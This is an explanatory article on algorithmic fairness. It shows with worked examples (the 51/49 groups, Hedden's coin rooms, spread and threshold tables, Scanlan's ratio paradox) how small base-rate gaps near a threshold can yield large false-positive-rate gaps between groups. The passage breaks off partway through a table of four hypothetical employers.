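# How small base-rate gaps near a decision threshold produce large gaps in false-positive rates between groups

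## Base rates, risk scores, thresholds and false positives

Many institutions decide how to treat people by estimating risk. A bank estimates the chance that an applicant will default on a loan, and a court estimates the chance that a defendant will be rearrested if released. A statistical model turns what the institution knows about a person into a risk score, and the institution acts against everyone whose score reaches a fixed threshold. Some of these people, the false positives, would have repaid the loan or avoided rearrest. Researchers who compare two groups, such as men and women or black and white defendants, often find that one group has a much higher false-positive rate, meaning that the system flags a larger share of its members who would have repaid or avoided rearrest. The dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict rearrest, made this disparity famous.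 Bad data or a bad model can cause it, but it also arises when every risk estimate is accurate, and it can then be many times larger than the difference in risk between the groups.

### The terms

The outcome is the event the model predicts, such as default or rearrest. People who have the outcome are called positives and the rest negatives, whether or not the outcome is good. A group's base rate is the share of its members who are positives.

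A person's true risk is the probability of the outcome given the information available. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, write it as r(x) = Pr(Y = 1 | X = x), where x stands for the attributes the decision maker can see and Y equals 1 if the outcome happens. If a lender sees only age, income and credit history, two applicants who match on all three have the same true risk, even if one of them will default and the other will not. The average true risk in a group equals the group's base rate.

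A risk score is a model's estimate of a person's true risk, expressed as a probability. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) defines scores as calibrated if, within each group, about a fraction z of the people with a score of z turn out to be positives. Scores that equal the true risks are always calibrated, but much cruder scores can be too. If a model gave every member of a group the group's base rate, its scores would be calibrated but useless for telling the members apart.

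The threshold is the score at or above which the institution flags a person. Its position usually reflects a judgment about costs. In a simple version of the bail decision that Corbett-Davies and Goel work through, detaining a defendant always costs c and prevents a crime with probability r. Preventing a crime is worth b. Detention is worthwhile when r × b is at least c, so the threshold is c/b. If preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of a detention, the threshold is 50%.

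The error rates are easiest to see in a case small enough to count by hand. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, imagines people in a room, each holding a coin whose label gives its exact chance of landing heads. Heads is the outcome, the label is the risk score and the threshold is 0.5. Of the 20 people in the room, 12 hold coins labelled 0.75 and 8 hold coins labelled 0.125, so the rule flags the 12. Suppose the coins land exactly in proportion to their labels:

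| | Positives (heads) | Negatives (tails) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| All | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of negatives that the rule flags, here 3 of 10, or 30%. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of positives that it fails to flag, 1 of 10, or 10%. The true-positive rate is one minus the FNR, or 90%. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who are positives, 9 of 12, or 75%.

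The FPR is easy to confuse with the false discovery rate, which is the share of flagged people who are negatives. Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018) list the two as separate measures in *Aequitas*, a toolkit for auditing models. The false discovery rate equals one minus the PPV, so in the room it is 3 of 12, or 25%. Even the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* confuses them. It defines the false-positive rate with the people predicted to have the trait as the denominator, which gives the false discovery rate. The difference matters below because the two rates can be far apart and only one of them changes sharply with the threshold.

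Hedden's example has a second room, where 10 people hold coins labelled 0.6 and 10 hold coins labelled 0.4. Its base rate is also 50% and its scores are also exactly right, yet its FPR and FNR are both 40% and its PPV is 60%. The rooms differ in their risk distributions, meaning how the true risks are distributed among the people in them. The second room's distribution has a smaller spread. Its risks lie closer to the average, which here is also the threshold, so more of its people are near toss-ups. Calibration therefore guarantees neither equal error rates nor equal PPV. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) also makes the point about PPV, and it calls the requirement that FPR and FNR both be equal across groups "error-rate balance".

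### The 51% and 49% groups

Menghani, McFowland and Neill (2023), in *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact*, give an example in which every defendant in group A has a 51% chance of reoffending and every defendant in group B has a 49% chance. The system predicts these probabilities exactly and classes anyone above 50% as high-risk.

If each group has 1,000 people, Group A will have, on average, 510 positives and 490 negatives. Everyone in Group A has a score of 51%, so the system flags them all, including the 490 negatives, and the group's FPR is 100%. Group B will have, on average, 490 positives and 510 negatives. Everyone in Group B has a score of 49%, so the system flags nobody and the group's FPR is 0%. A gap of two percentage points in base rates therefore produces a gap of 100 points in FPRs.

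The false-negative rates are the reverse of the false-positive rates. The system misses none of group A's 510 positives and all 490 of group B's, so the false-negative rate is 0% for group A and 100% for group B.

The scores are calibrated, since 51% of the people with a score of 51% reoffend, and 49% of the people with a score of 49% do. *Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) explains that calibrated scores can still produce such unequal error rates because calibration and the false-positive rate (FPR) both depend on the number of false positives, but as shares of different totals. The 490 false positives in group A are 49% of the people with a score of 51%, as the score implies, but they are 100% of the people in the group who do not reoffend. The system has no information that separates these 490 from the people who do reoffend, so it cannot classify any of them as low risk without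 doing the same for some who reoffend.

Long gives a less extreme example with invented numbers. The organizer of a caving trip wants to exclude people over six feet tall but does not know anyone's height, and so judges by stride length. Men and women with the same stride length are equally likely to be too tall. The rule might still exclude 20 of the 100 women who would have fitted (20%) and 40 of the 80 men who would have fitted (50%). Men are taller on average, so more of them have long strides and fewer would have fitted. Their higher rate therefore does not mean that stride length exaggerates their height.

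A two-point difference in risk is small enough that chance can hide or reverse it in the recorded outcomes. The counts above are averages. If each person's outcome is independent of the others', the number of reoffenders in a group of 1,000 typically varies by about 16 in either direction. In roughly one pair of such groups in five, group B would have at least as many reoffenders as group A. The system would still flag everyone in A and no one in B, so the FPRs would still be 100% and 0%.

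### When the groups really are different

Menghani and colleagues compare this case with one in which everyone in group A has a 99% chance of reoffending and everyone in group B has a 1% chance. With the threshold still at 50%, the system again flags all of A and none of B, so the FPRs are again 100% and 0%. Anyone who looked only at the error rates could not tell the two cases apart.

| | 51% against 49% | 99% against 1% |
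|---|---|---|
| Base-rate gap | 2 points | 98 points |
| FPR gap | 100 points | 100 points |
| FPR gap divided by base-rate gap | 50 | about 1.02 |
| Negatives flagged in group A | 490 | 10 |
| Positives missed in group B | 490 | 10 |
| Mistakes among all 2,000 people | 980 | 20 |
| Mistakes if the system flagged nobody | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The third row gives the multiplier, which is the FPR gap divided by the base-rate gap that produces it. The two gaps have to be judged together, because an FPR gap of 100 points is fifty times the base-rate gap in the first case and about equal to it in the second. The last two rows show the effect on the number of mistakes, which can't be seen from the rates alone. With risks of 99% and 1%, treating the groups differently prevents 980 of the 1,000 mistakes that the system would make by flagging nobody. With risks of 51% and 49%, it prevents only 20, and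 it does so by placing every mistaken flag on one group.

Menghani and colleagues conclude that the 98-point difference could justify the disparity and that the two-point difference does not. Similarly, they suggest that a 20-point FPR gap might be acceptable between groups with base rates of 99% and 1% but unacceptable between groups with base rates of 51% and 49%. Their formal criterion limits the FPR gap to a chosen multiple of the base-rate gap. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) also uses proportion, requiring a disparity in a model's output to have a commensurate disparity in what the model is meant to measure. That test compares the share of each group that the model flags, counting both positives and negatives. The 51/49 system would fail it too, because it flags 100% of one group and 0% of the other when their base rates differ by only two points.

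A gap that is small in percentage points can be large in relative terms. Base rates of 1% and 3% are also two points apart, but one group's risk is triple the other's. Error rates can be compared by ratio too. Saleiro and colleagues divide one group's FPR by the other's, which is informative in many audits but doesn't work here because group B's rate is zero. The multiplier uses percentage-point differences throughout, so it is best read alongside the base rates.

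The 51/49 case is extreme because every member of a group has the same risk. Real groups have members on both sides of any sensible threshold, so the disparity is usually much smaller. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with base rates of 50% and 30% and calibrated scores from a signal that separates positives from negatives equally well in both groups. Suppose the signal follows bell curves of equal width among positives and negatives, with centres 1.25 standard deviations apart. At a threshold of 50%, the FPRs are then 26.6% and 9.6%. A base-rate difference of 20 points therefore produces an FPR gap of 17 points, a multiplier of 0.85. Perfect scores can produce a multiplier of 50, but they don't always do so.

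### Protected groups, burdens and benefits

The arithmetic applies to any two groups. The groups that matter most in practice are protected groups, defined by a trait on which the law restricts discrimination, such as race or sex. The traits and settings covered vary by statute. *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a set of course notes for Stanford's MS&E 125, lists the main US statutes, including Title VII of the Civil Rights Act for employment, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act.

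Under the US doctrine of disparate impact, a group-level disparity can be unlawful even if nobody intended it. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), an employer required a high school diploma for promotion, which shut out most of its black employees. The Supreme Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance and held the requirement unlawful, whatever the employer's motive. Corbett-Davies and Goel stress that the doctrine covers only unjustified disparities, so the same requirement would have been legal if the work had needed a diploma. A difference in error rates therefore does not by itself settle whether a practice is legal.

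How much a false positive matters also depends on what happens to the person flagged. In the examples so far, a flag brings a burden, such as detention or a refused loan, and a false positive is someone who bears it needlessly. But institutions also use risk scores to decide whom to help. Saleiro and colleagues contrast housing inspections, which can end in fines and repair costs, with housing assistance for people at risk of homelessness. They advise auditors to look mainly at false positives when the intervention can hurt people and at false negatives when it mostly helps them. Chouldechova gives an example from criminal justice, the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which US federal courts use to direct efforts at reducing risk, so a high score may bring something closer to a benefit.

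The same prediction can serve different purposes. Long imagines officials who use COMPAS scores to give cash to the people most likely to be rearrested. A false positive would then receive money without being in the target group, and the person with a complaint would be the false negative, who was in the target group but got nothing. If the system in the 51/49 case handed out cash, it would pay everyone in group A, and the people with a complaint would be the 490 positives in group B.

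## How the false-positive gap follows from the two groups' risks

In the 51/49 example, everyone in a group had the same risk. When risks vary within the groups, the gap in false-positive rates (FPRs) depends mostly on how many people have risks close to the threshold. A formula for the FPR shows why, and the multiplier follows from it.

### The formula for the false-positive rate

Of 100 people with a calibrated score of 70%, about 30 will be negatives. A person with risk r therefore adds 1 − r to the expected number of negatives in the group. Adding up these amounts over the whole group gives its expected negatives, and adding them up over the flagged people alone gives its expected false positives. The FPR is the second total divided by the first. In a group large enough for chance to matter little, it is

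FPR(t) = E[(1 − R) · 1(R ≥ t)] / (1 − m)

R is the risk of a person picked at random from the group, t is the threshold, and m is the group's average risk, which equals its base rate. E is the average over the group. The term 1(R ≥ t) equals 1 for people at or above the threshold and 0 for everyone else, so people below the threshold add nothing to the numerator. The numerator is therefore the share of the group who are negative and flagged, and the denominator is the share who are negative.

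In Hedden's first room of coins, the 12 flagged people each have a risk of 0.75, so they add 12 × 0.25 = 3 false positives. The other 8 each have a risk of 0.125, so they add 8 × 0.875 = 7 true negatives. The FPR is 3 out of 10, or 30%, which matches the count by hand.

The formula works for any calibrated score, including a crude one, because it uses only the share of negatives at each score. It fails if the scores are wrong for a group. For example, if a model overstates everyone's risk, 1 − r understates the share of negatives. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that, with accurate scores, the risk distribution and the threshold determine nearly every measure researchers use to compare groups. Two groups with the same distribution and threshold must have the same FPR, so any gap under a shared threshold must come from a difference between the distributions.

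The formula also shows how much flagging each person affects the group's FPR. In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) study models that are about equally accurate but flag different people. They calculate that unflagging one person with risk p lowers the group's FPR by 1 − p divided by the sum of 1 − p across the group. In a group of 1,000 with a base rate of 49%, that sum is 510, so flagging or unflagging a person with a 50% risk changes the FPR by 0.5/510, or about 0.1 percentage points. The effect is a fifth as large for a person with a 90% risk, because that person is much less likely to be a negative.

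### What a small rise in risk does

Suppose groups A and B have risk distributions of the same shape, but A's is higher by a small amount d. The base-rate gap is then d. We can find the gap in false-positive rates by starting with group B and raising everyone's risk by d.

Some people who were just below the threshold now reach it. They make up about f(t) × d of the group, where f(t) is the density of the distribution at the threshold, a measure of how crowded the distribution is there. Their risks are close to t, so about a fraction 1 − t of them are negatives, which adds about (1 − t)f(t)d to the numerator of the formula.

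The people who were already above the threshold stay flagged, but each is now less likely to be a negative by d. If S(t) is the share of the group they make up, the top line loses S(t)d. The group as a whole also has fewer negatives, so the bottom line falls from 1 − m to 1 − m − d. The new rate is

new FPR ≈ [(1 − m)FPR(t) + (1 − t)f(t)d − S(t)d] / (1 − m − d)

Subtracting the old rate, and ignoring terms in d², which are tiny when d is small, leaves

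change in FPR ≈ d × [(1 − t)f(t) − S(t) + FPR(t)] / (1 − m)

Everything after d is the multiplier. When the threshold is near the group's average risk, 1 − t and 1 − m nearly cancel and the first term is about f(t). The multiplier is then roughly

f(t) − [S(t) − FPR(t)] / (1 − m)

If the density f(t) is 5, about 5% of the group falls within each percentage point of risk around the threshold. Raising everyone's risk by one point therefore moves about 5% of the group over the threshold and raises the FPR by about 5 points.

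The second part is a correction that usually lowers the multiplier. Negatives tend to have lower risks than positives, so the rule flags a smaller share of the negatives than of the whole group, and S(t) is at least as large as FPR(t). The correction also equals m/(1 − m) times the difference between the true-positive rate and the FPR. That difference cannot exceed 1, so the correction cannot exceed 1 in a group with a base rate of 50%. When many people are close to the threshold, the correction makes little difference to the multiplier.

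### A check with evenly spread risks

Menghani and colleagues test their fairness criterion on simulated groups whose risks are spread evenly around averages of 51% for group A and 49% for group B. In one version, group A's risks range from 41% to 61% and group B's from 39% to 59%. The decision threshold is 50%.

The rule flags everyone in A with a risk from 50% to 61%, which is 55% of the group. Their average risk is 55.5%, so 44.5% of them are negatives. Flagged negatives are therefore 0.55 × 0.445, or 24.5%, of the group. All negatives make up 49% of the group, so the FPR is 49.9%. In B, the rule flags 45% of the group, with an average risk of 54.5%. Flagged negatives are 0.45 × 0.455, or 20.5%, of the group, and all negatives make up 51%, so the FPR is 40.1%. The FPRs differ by 9.8 points and the base rates by two, so the multiplier is 4.9.

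The approximation gives the same answer for a group halfway between the two, with risks from 40% to 60%. All of its members fit within 20 points of risk, so each point contains 5% of them and f(t) is 5. The rule flags half of them, and the FPR is 45%. The multiplier is

[0.5 × 5 − 0.5 + 0.45] / 0.5 = 4.9

The density contributes 5.0 and the correction subtracts 0.1. Starting from B's distribution instead gives 4.8, and starting from A's gives 5.0. Starting from the halfway group is most accurate because the errors in the two directions almost cancel.

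The same shift moves the false-negative rates by the same amount in the opposite direction. The rule misses 40.1% of A's positives and 49.9% of B's.

Menghani and colleagues calculate a slightly higher ratio for these groups, 4.97, because they divide the FPR gap by the gap in average risk among the negatives (1.97 points), whereas the multiplier uses the base-rate gap (two points).

### Who the extra false positives are

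With 1,000 people in each group, the expected numbers are:

| | Group B | Group A |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 550 |
| Negatives | 510 | 490 |
| False positives | 205 | 245 |
| FPR | 40.1% | 49.9% |

Group A has 40 more false positives than group B, and almost all of the extra ones are people just above the threshold. We can pair each person in B with the person at the same place in A's risk distribution, whose risk is two points higher. The rule flags neither person in 450 of the pairs and both people in another 450. In the pairs where it flags both, A has about 9 fewer false positives than B because its members are slightly riskier.

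That leaves 100 pairs in which the rule flags only the member of group A. In these pairs, the people from A have risks between 50% and 52%, and their counterparts from B between 48% and 50%. About 49 of the 100 people from A are negatives. These false positives offset the 9 fewer elsewhere and account for the whole net increase.

These 49 people each have about a 51% chance of the outcome, which is close to the average for group A, and they are not unusually dangerous or hard to assess. Each has a counterpart in group B whose risk is two percentage points lower and whom the rule does not flag. The 100 flags in group A also catch about 51 positives, while the rule misses about 49 positives among the counterparts in group B. The rule therefore wrongly flags more people in group A but also misses fewer of its positives.

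The newly flagged people raise the FPR by 9.6 points. Having fewer false positives among people flagged in both groups lowers it by about 1.8 points, and having fewer negatives in A raises it by about 2.0. The last two effects nearly cancel, so the number of people at the threshold is a good guide to the multiplier here.

The positive predictive value (PPV) is 55.5% in A and 54.5% in B, so a flag is almost equally likely to be right in either group. Corbett-Davies and Goel find a similar contrast between the PPV and the FPR when they plot both for a family of model risk distributions. Both rise with the base rate, but the FPR is "particularly sensitive" to it.

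### Where the approximation fails

The formula applies to small shifts. Over a larger shift, the density at the threshold can change, and the multiplier changes with it. In the example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the multiplier of 0.85 is an average over the 20 points between base rates of 30% and 50%. Under the bell-curve assumption used there, an extra point of base rate adds about 0.65 points to the FPR at a base rate of 30% and about 1.05 points at 50%.

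The FPR gap cannot exceed 100 points. If two groups have risks spread evenly within ten points of 60% and 40%, a 50% threshold flags essentially all of the first group and none of the second, so the gap is 100 points. The approximation gives 98, which is close. Moving the averages to 70% and 30% doubles the base-rate gap to 40 points, but the FPR gap stays at 100 while the approximation gives an impossible 196. With a two-point base-rate gap, the multiplier can be at most 50. The 51/49 example reaches that limit, but the approximation can't be applied there because everyone in a group has the same risk, so the distribution has no density to put into the formula.

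Real groups also rarely differ by a uniform shift. Risks cannot exceed 100%, so a distribution that already reaches 100% cannot shift upward. In the bell-curve example, a higher base rate raises middling risks more than risks near 0% or 100%. Near a base rate of 50%, the multiplier is 1.05, which equals the density at the threshold, with no correction. A uniform shift of the same distribution would give only 0.58. The correction matters a lot here because the spread is wide and the density at the threshold is low.

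When the two groups' risk distributions have different shapes, their FPRs can differ even if their base rates are equal, as in Hedden's two rooms. That difference can't be expressed as a multiple of the base-rate gap, because the gap is zero.

The groups' risk distributions may also differ in shape far from the threshold. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine prosecutors who start to enforce low-level drug laws, mostly against black people. The new defendants have a low risk of violent reoffending, so courts release them. The number of false positives stays the same, but the number of negatives grows, so the FPR falls. Suppose 500 people with a 5% risk join the 1,000 in group A above. The rule flags none of them, but they add 475 negatives, and the group's FPR drops from 49.9% to 25.4% even though the original 1,000 people's risks and flags are unchanged.

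### Which group has the higher rate

The group with the higher base rate can have the lower FPR. Suppose half of group A has a risk of 21% and half a risk of 81%, while half of group B has a risk of 19% and half a risk of 79%. A's base rate is again 51% and B's is 49%. With the threshold at 50%, nobody is close to it, so the two-point difference in risk moves no one across. It only makes the flagged people in A slightly more likely to be positives. In groups of 1,000, A has 95 false positives among 490 negatives, an FPR of 19.4%, and B has 105 among 510, an FPR of 20.6%. The formula gives the same result, because a density of zero at the threshold leaves only the correction and makes the multiplier negative.

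The monotone likelihood ratio property rules this out. It requires that the ratio of A's density to B's density never fall as risk increases. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, show that the property holds exactly when the share of people at a given risk who belong to A, out of both groups combined, never falls as risk increases.

If the property holds, A's FPR is at least as high as B's at every threshold. The proof is short. Let a(r) and b(r) be the densities of risk in the two groups, and let m_A and m_B be their average risks. Among the negatives alone, the densities are

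a_N(r) = (1 − r)a(r) / (1 − m_A)

b_N(r) = (1 − r)b(r) / (1 − m_B)

Dividing a_N(r) by b_N(r) cancels the factor 1 − r and leaves a(r)/b(r) times a constant, so this ratio also never falls as risk increases. Both densities have a total area of 1, so neither can be higher than the other everywhere. There is therefore some risk c such that a_N is no higher than b_N below c and no lower than b_N above it.

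The FPR is the area under a group's negative density to the right of the threshold. If the threshold is at or above c, A has at least as much area to the right as B. If the threshold is below c, A has no more area to the left than B, so it has at least as much to the right. A's FPR is therefore at least B's at any threshold.

The same argument works with other weights. Replacing 1 − r with r shows that A's true-positive rate is at least as high as B's, so the rule misses no larger a share of A's positives than of B's. Using no weight shows that the rule flags at least as large a share of A as of B. Gaebler and Goel's *Supporting Information for A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* gives the general result that any non-negative reweighting preserves the ordering of the two distributions.

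The evenly spread groups have the property because only B has members between 39% and 41%, the groups are equally dense between 41% and 59%, and only A has members between 59% and 61%. Gaebler and Goel list several standard families of distributions that can have it too. Two bell curves have it only if their spreads are equal. Two beta distributions, a flexible family for quantities between 0 and 1, have it if their curves cross exactly once.

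The group with the higher base rate can have the lower false-positive rate, usually because risks are spread differently in the two groups. Which group has the higher rate can then depend on the threshold. Suppose half of one group has a risk of 21% and the other half has a risk of 81%, while everyone in a second group has a risk of 49%. The base rates are 51% and 49%. At a threshold of 50%, the false-positive rate is 19.4% in the first group and 0% in the second. At a threshold of 45%, it is still 19.4% in the first group but 100% in the second.

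### How researchers use the property

Gaebler and Goel use the property to test whether a decision maker holds two groups to different thresholds. Researchers commonly test for this in two ways. In lending, a benchmark test compares how often each group gets loans, and an outcome test compares how often each group's borrowers repay. A group that gets fewer loans may have faced discrimination. So may a group whose borrowers repay unusually well, since the lender may have accepted only its safest applicants. Either test can mislead when the groups' risks differ.

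If the lender applies one threshold to everyone and the property holds, the group with the higher average chance of repaying gets loans at least as often, and its borrowers repay at least as reliably. If there are differences, the benchmark test points to discrimination against the group with the lower average, and the outcome test points to discrimination against the group with the higher average. So if the property holds and both tests point to the same group, the lender cannot have used a single threshold, and Gaebler and Goel prove that this group faced a higher threshold. They applied the combined test to 2.8 million police stops by 56 agencies in California and found widespread discrimination in searches of black and Hispanic people.

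The guarantee depends on the property. In one of their illustrations, a lender approves applicants whose chance of repaying is above 50%, and the spread of those chances differs between two groups. The lender approves 50% of the first group and 38% of the second, and the approved borrowers repay 62% and 67% of the time, respectively. Comparing either the approval rates or the repayment rates would wrongly suggest discrimination against the second group, since the lender uses the same threshold for both.

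Gaebler and Goel therefore checked the property in data on loan defaults, bar exam results, rearrests and contraband found by police. They estimated people's risks and plotted how each group's share changed as risk increased. The property held approximately in all four settings, and their simulations suggested that the combined test still works with violations of that size. The risk estimates are imperfect. For example, the lending data include repayment only for people who received loans. Gaebler and Goel expect the property to hold roughly when decision makers can separate high and low risks about equally well in each group. A clear failure might be a warning sign, because if a lender ignored useful information about minority applicants, the spread of their estimated risks would differ from that of other applicants.

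Camp (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, applies the monotone likelihood ratio property to error rates. The theorem requires each score to correspond to the same outcome rate in both groups, and higher scores to correspond to higher rates, but the scores need not be probabilities. If the score distributions have the property, the group with the higher base rate has the higher FPR and the lower false-negative rate at every threshold that leaves some people on each side. An auditor can check these conditions on the model's own scores, without knowing anyone's true risk. Camp finds that the COMPAS scores of black and white defendants are approximately calibrated in this sense and that the ratio of their distributions rises as required.

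Camp also proves a lower bound on the disparity, expressed as a ratio. With base rates of 51% and 49%, either A's FPR is at least 0.51/0.49 = 1.04 times B's, or B's false-negative rate is at least 1.04 times A's. The first holds whenever A has at least as many false positives per 1,000 people as B, because A has fewer negatives. But the bound is a poor guide to the size of the gap. In the evenly spread example, A's FPR is 1.24 times B's, and in the 51/49 example, B's FPR is zero, so the ratio has no limit.

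Camp warns against using these results to set an expected range for the disparity between groups. The arithmetic above is consistent with that warning. With accurate scores and a threshold of 50%, a two-point difference in base rates occurred with FPR gaps of 100 points, 9.8 points and −1.2 points.

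## How the threshold's position and the spread of risks change the gap

A two-point difference in base rates can produce an FPR gap of 100 points or of one point, even when the two groups' risk distributions have the same shape. The gap depends mostly on how many people are close to the threshold, which changes with the spread of the risks and the position of the threshold. The examples below change the spread and the position one at a time. Unless stated otherwise, the base rates are 51% for group A and 49% for group B, and every score equals the person's true risk.

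### A wider spread shrinks the gap

The evenly spread groups in the previous section had risks within ten points of their average. The table shows how their FPRs change as that half-width, k, varies and the threshold stays at 50%.

| Half-width k | Risks in A | Risks in B | FPR in A | FPR in B | FPR gap | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 50–52% | 48–50% | 100% | 0% | 100 points | 50 |
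| 3 points | 48–54% | 46–52% | 65.3% | 32.0% | 33.3 points | 16.6 |
| 10 points | 41–61% | 39–59% | 49.9% | 40.1% | 9.8 points | 4.9 |
| 20 points | 31–71% | 29–69% | 42.3% | 37.7% | 4.6 points | 2.3 |
| 49 points | 2–100% | 0–98% | 26.0% | 25.0% | 1.1 points | 0.5 |

(The gaps come from the unrounded rates.)

As before, raising everyone's risk by two points moves a two-point band of people over the threshold. When k is 3, a group's risks span six points, so the band contains a third of the group. When k is 20, they span 40 points, so the band contains a twentieth. In general, the band contains 1/k of the group, and the FPR gap is close to 100/k points unless the spread is very wide.

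At the widest spread, the FPR gap is smaller than the base-rate gap. In groups of 1,000, the rule flags about 20 more people in A than in B, and about 10 of them are negatives. But the other 490 people flagged in A are each two percentage points less likely to be negatives than their counterparts in B, so they include about 10 fewer false positives. Both groups therefore have between 127 and 128 false positives, and A's FPR is slightly higher only because A has 490 negatives and B has 510.

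In the four rows where the rule flags people in both groups, the positive predictive value (PPV) is always one point higher in A than in B, even though the FPR gap falls from 33.3 points to 1.1. An auditor who looked only at PPVs would not see that the spread affects the disparity.

### The formula for evenly spread risks

Menghani and colleagues derive a formula for this example. When k is at least 1, their ratio is

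(75/k) × (4999 − k²) / (7497 − k²)

For small k, the k² terms hardly matter. Since 4999/7497 is almost exactly two-thirds, the formula reduces to about 50/k, so doubling the spread roughly halves the ratio.

This ratio differs from the multiplier because it uses the negatives' average risks instead of the base rates. If a group's average risk is m and the variance of its risks is v, the negatives' average is m − v/(1 − m). The amount subtracted is slightly larger in A, where 1 − m is smaller, so the negatives' averages are less than two points apart. The ratio and the multiplier are almost equal when the spread is narrow. But at a half-width of 49 points, the negatives average 34.7% in A and 33.3% in B, and the ratio is 0.78 while the multiplier is 0.53.

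Dividing by the base-rate gap instead gives

multiplier = (4999 − k²) / (99.96k) ≈ 50/k − k/100

The term 50/k is the density of risks at the threshold, and k/100 is the correction from the previous section, which grows from 0.03 when k is 3 to 0.49 when k is 49. The multiplier falls to 1 when the half-width k is about 37 points. With a wider spread, the FPR gap is smaller than the base-rate gap.

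Menghani and colleagues checked their formula by simulation. They gave group A's risks to one subgroup of people in the COMPAS data and group B's to everyone else, then drew outcomes at random. Next, they ran a program that searches for subgroups whose FPR gap exceeds a chosen multiple of the gap in average risk. At a half-width of 3 points, for example, the formula implies that the program should find the subgroup only if the chosen multiple is below 16.7. Over 100 runs at each setting, the results matched the predicted cutoffs well.

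### Moving the threshold away from the average

Now suppose the risks in both groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 5 points, so about two-thirds of each group lies within 5 points of its average. The spread stays fixed while the threshold moves.

| Threshold | FPR in A | FPR in B | FPR gap | A's FPR divided by B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 98.2% | 95.6% | 2.6 points | 1.03 |
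| 45% | 86.5% | 76.0% | 10.5 points | 1.14 |
| 50% | 53.9% | 38.2% | 15.7 points | 1.41 |
| 55% | 18.2% | 9.6% | 8.6 points | 1.90 |
| 60% | 2.8% | 1.0% | 1.7 points | 2.67 |

The gap is largest when the threshold is near the groups' average risk, because a bell curve is highest there. With 1,000 people in each group, a 50% threshold produces 264 false positives in A and 195 in B, a difference of 69. A 60% threshold produces 14 and 5. Few people in either group have risks around 60%, so the two-point difference between the groups moves few of them across the threshold. At 60%, the rule also misses 95.6% of the positives in A and 98.2% in B.

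The threshold's distance from the average risk matters only because fewer people usually have risks near a threshold that is far from the average. In the evenly spread groups with a half-width of 10 points, the density of people is constant across each group's range, so raising the threshold from 50% to 58% lowers the gap only from 9.8 points to 8.3. Between 59% and 61%, the gap falls to zero as the threshold passes the highest-risk members of A.

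The effect of the spread also depends on where the threshold is. The next table gives the FPR gap for bell curves of different widths:

| Standard deviation | FPR gap at a 50% threshold | FPR gap at a 60% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 38.2 points | 0.0 points |
| 5 points | 15.7 points | 1.7 points |
| 10 points | 7.6 points | 3.7 points |
| 15 points | 4.8 points | 3.0 points |

At a 50% threshold, spreading the risks out always reduces the gap. At 60%, it increases the gap at first, because a narrow distribution does not reach the threshold and a wider one does. The concentration of people at a risk 10 points from the average is greatest when the standard deviation is also about 10 points, and it falls as the spread widens further. A narrow spread is therefore a reason to expect a large FPR gap only if the threshold is close to the groups' averages.

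### Why ratios and percentage points disagree

When the threshold rises from 50% to 60%, the gap between the groups' false-positive rates falls from 15.7 percentage points to 1.7, but the ratio of the two rates rises from 1.4 to 2.7. An auditor would therefore report that the disparity had nearly doubled if they compared ratios, but that it had fallen by almost 90% if they subtracted the rates.

Both calculations are correct, because the gap equals B's rate × (ratio − 1) and can therefore shrink while the ratio grows, provided B's rate falls fast enough. The ratio grows because of the shape of the bell curve. B's risks are two points lower, so holding B to a 60% threshold is almost the same as holding A to a 62% threshold. Raising A's threshold by two points would spare about 30% of the flagged negatives if the threshold were near the average, but more than 60% of them if it were at 60%,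 where the curve thins out quickly.

Moonesinghe and Beckles (2015), in *Measuring health disparities*, point out that the ratio of two groups' rates and the gap between them can move in opposite directions when a disease becomes rarer or more common in both groups. In an example from Scanlan (2014), *Race and Mortality Revisited*, 37% of a disadvantaged group and 20% of an advantaged group fail a test. If the examiners lower the pass mark until only 5% of the advantaged group fail, about 13% of the disadvantaged group will fail, assuming scores follow a bell curve. The ratio of failure rates rises from 1.85 to 2.60, while the gap falls from 17 percentage points to 8.

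Income data follow the same pattern. Scanlan uses US figures for 2004, when 31.0% of black people and 14.9% of white people had incomes below 125% of the poverty line. For incomes below 75% of the line, the figures were 17.8% and 7.2%. Moving to the lower cutoff raises the black-to-white ratio from about 2.1 to 2.5 and lowers the gap from 16.1 percentage points to 10.6.

A second ratio compares how often each group's negatives avoid being flagged. In the bell-curve example, B's negatives are 1.34 times as likely as A's to avoid a flag at a 50% threshold, but only 1.02 times as likely at 60%. By this ratio the disparity shrinks as the threshold rises, while by the ratio of false-positive rates it grows, even though both ratios come from the same people and the same decisions.

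The choice of measure can mislead public bodies. Scanlan describes US regulators who urged mortgage lenders to deny fewer loans and schools to discipline fewer students, hoping to reduce the large racial ratios in those outcomes. Making a bad outcome rarer usually raises the ratio, so a lender that complied could look worse. He also contrasts two views within the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. A CDC official said that little room for disparities remained once immunization rates reached 95%. But a study from the CDC's statistics centre found that the largest black-white disparity in healthcare was in having a regular source of care, which 93.5% of black people and 96.9% of white people had. The gap was only 3.4 points, but black people were about twice as likely to lack a regular source of care.

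Scanlan then imagines four employers who hire from the same two groups:

| Employer | Advantaged group hired | Disadvantaged group hired | Ratio of hiring rates | Ratio of rejection rates | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 9.0% | 2.22 | 1.14 | 11.0 points |
| 2 | 40.0% | 22.6% | 1.77 | 1.29 | 17.4 points |
| 3 | 70.0% | 51.0% | 1.37 | 1.63 | 19.0 points |
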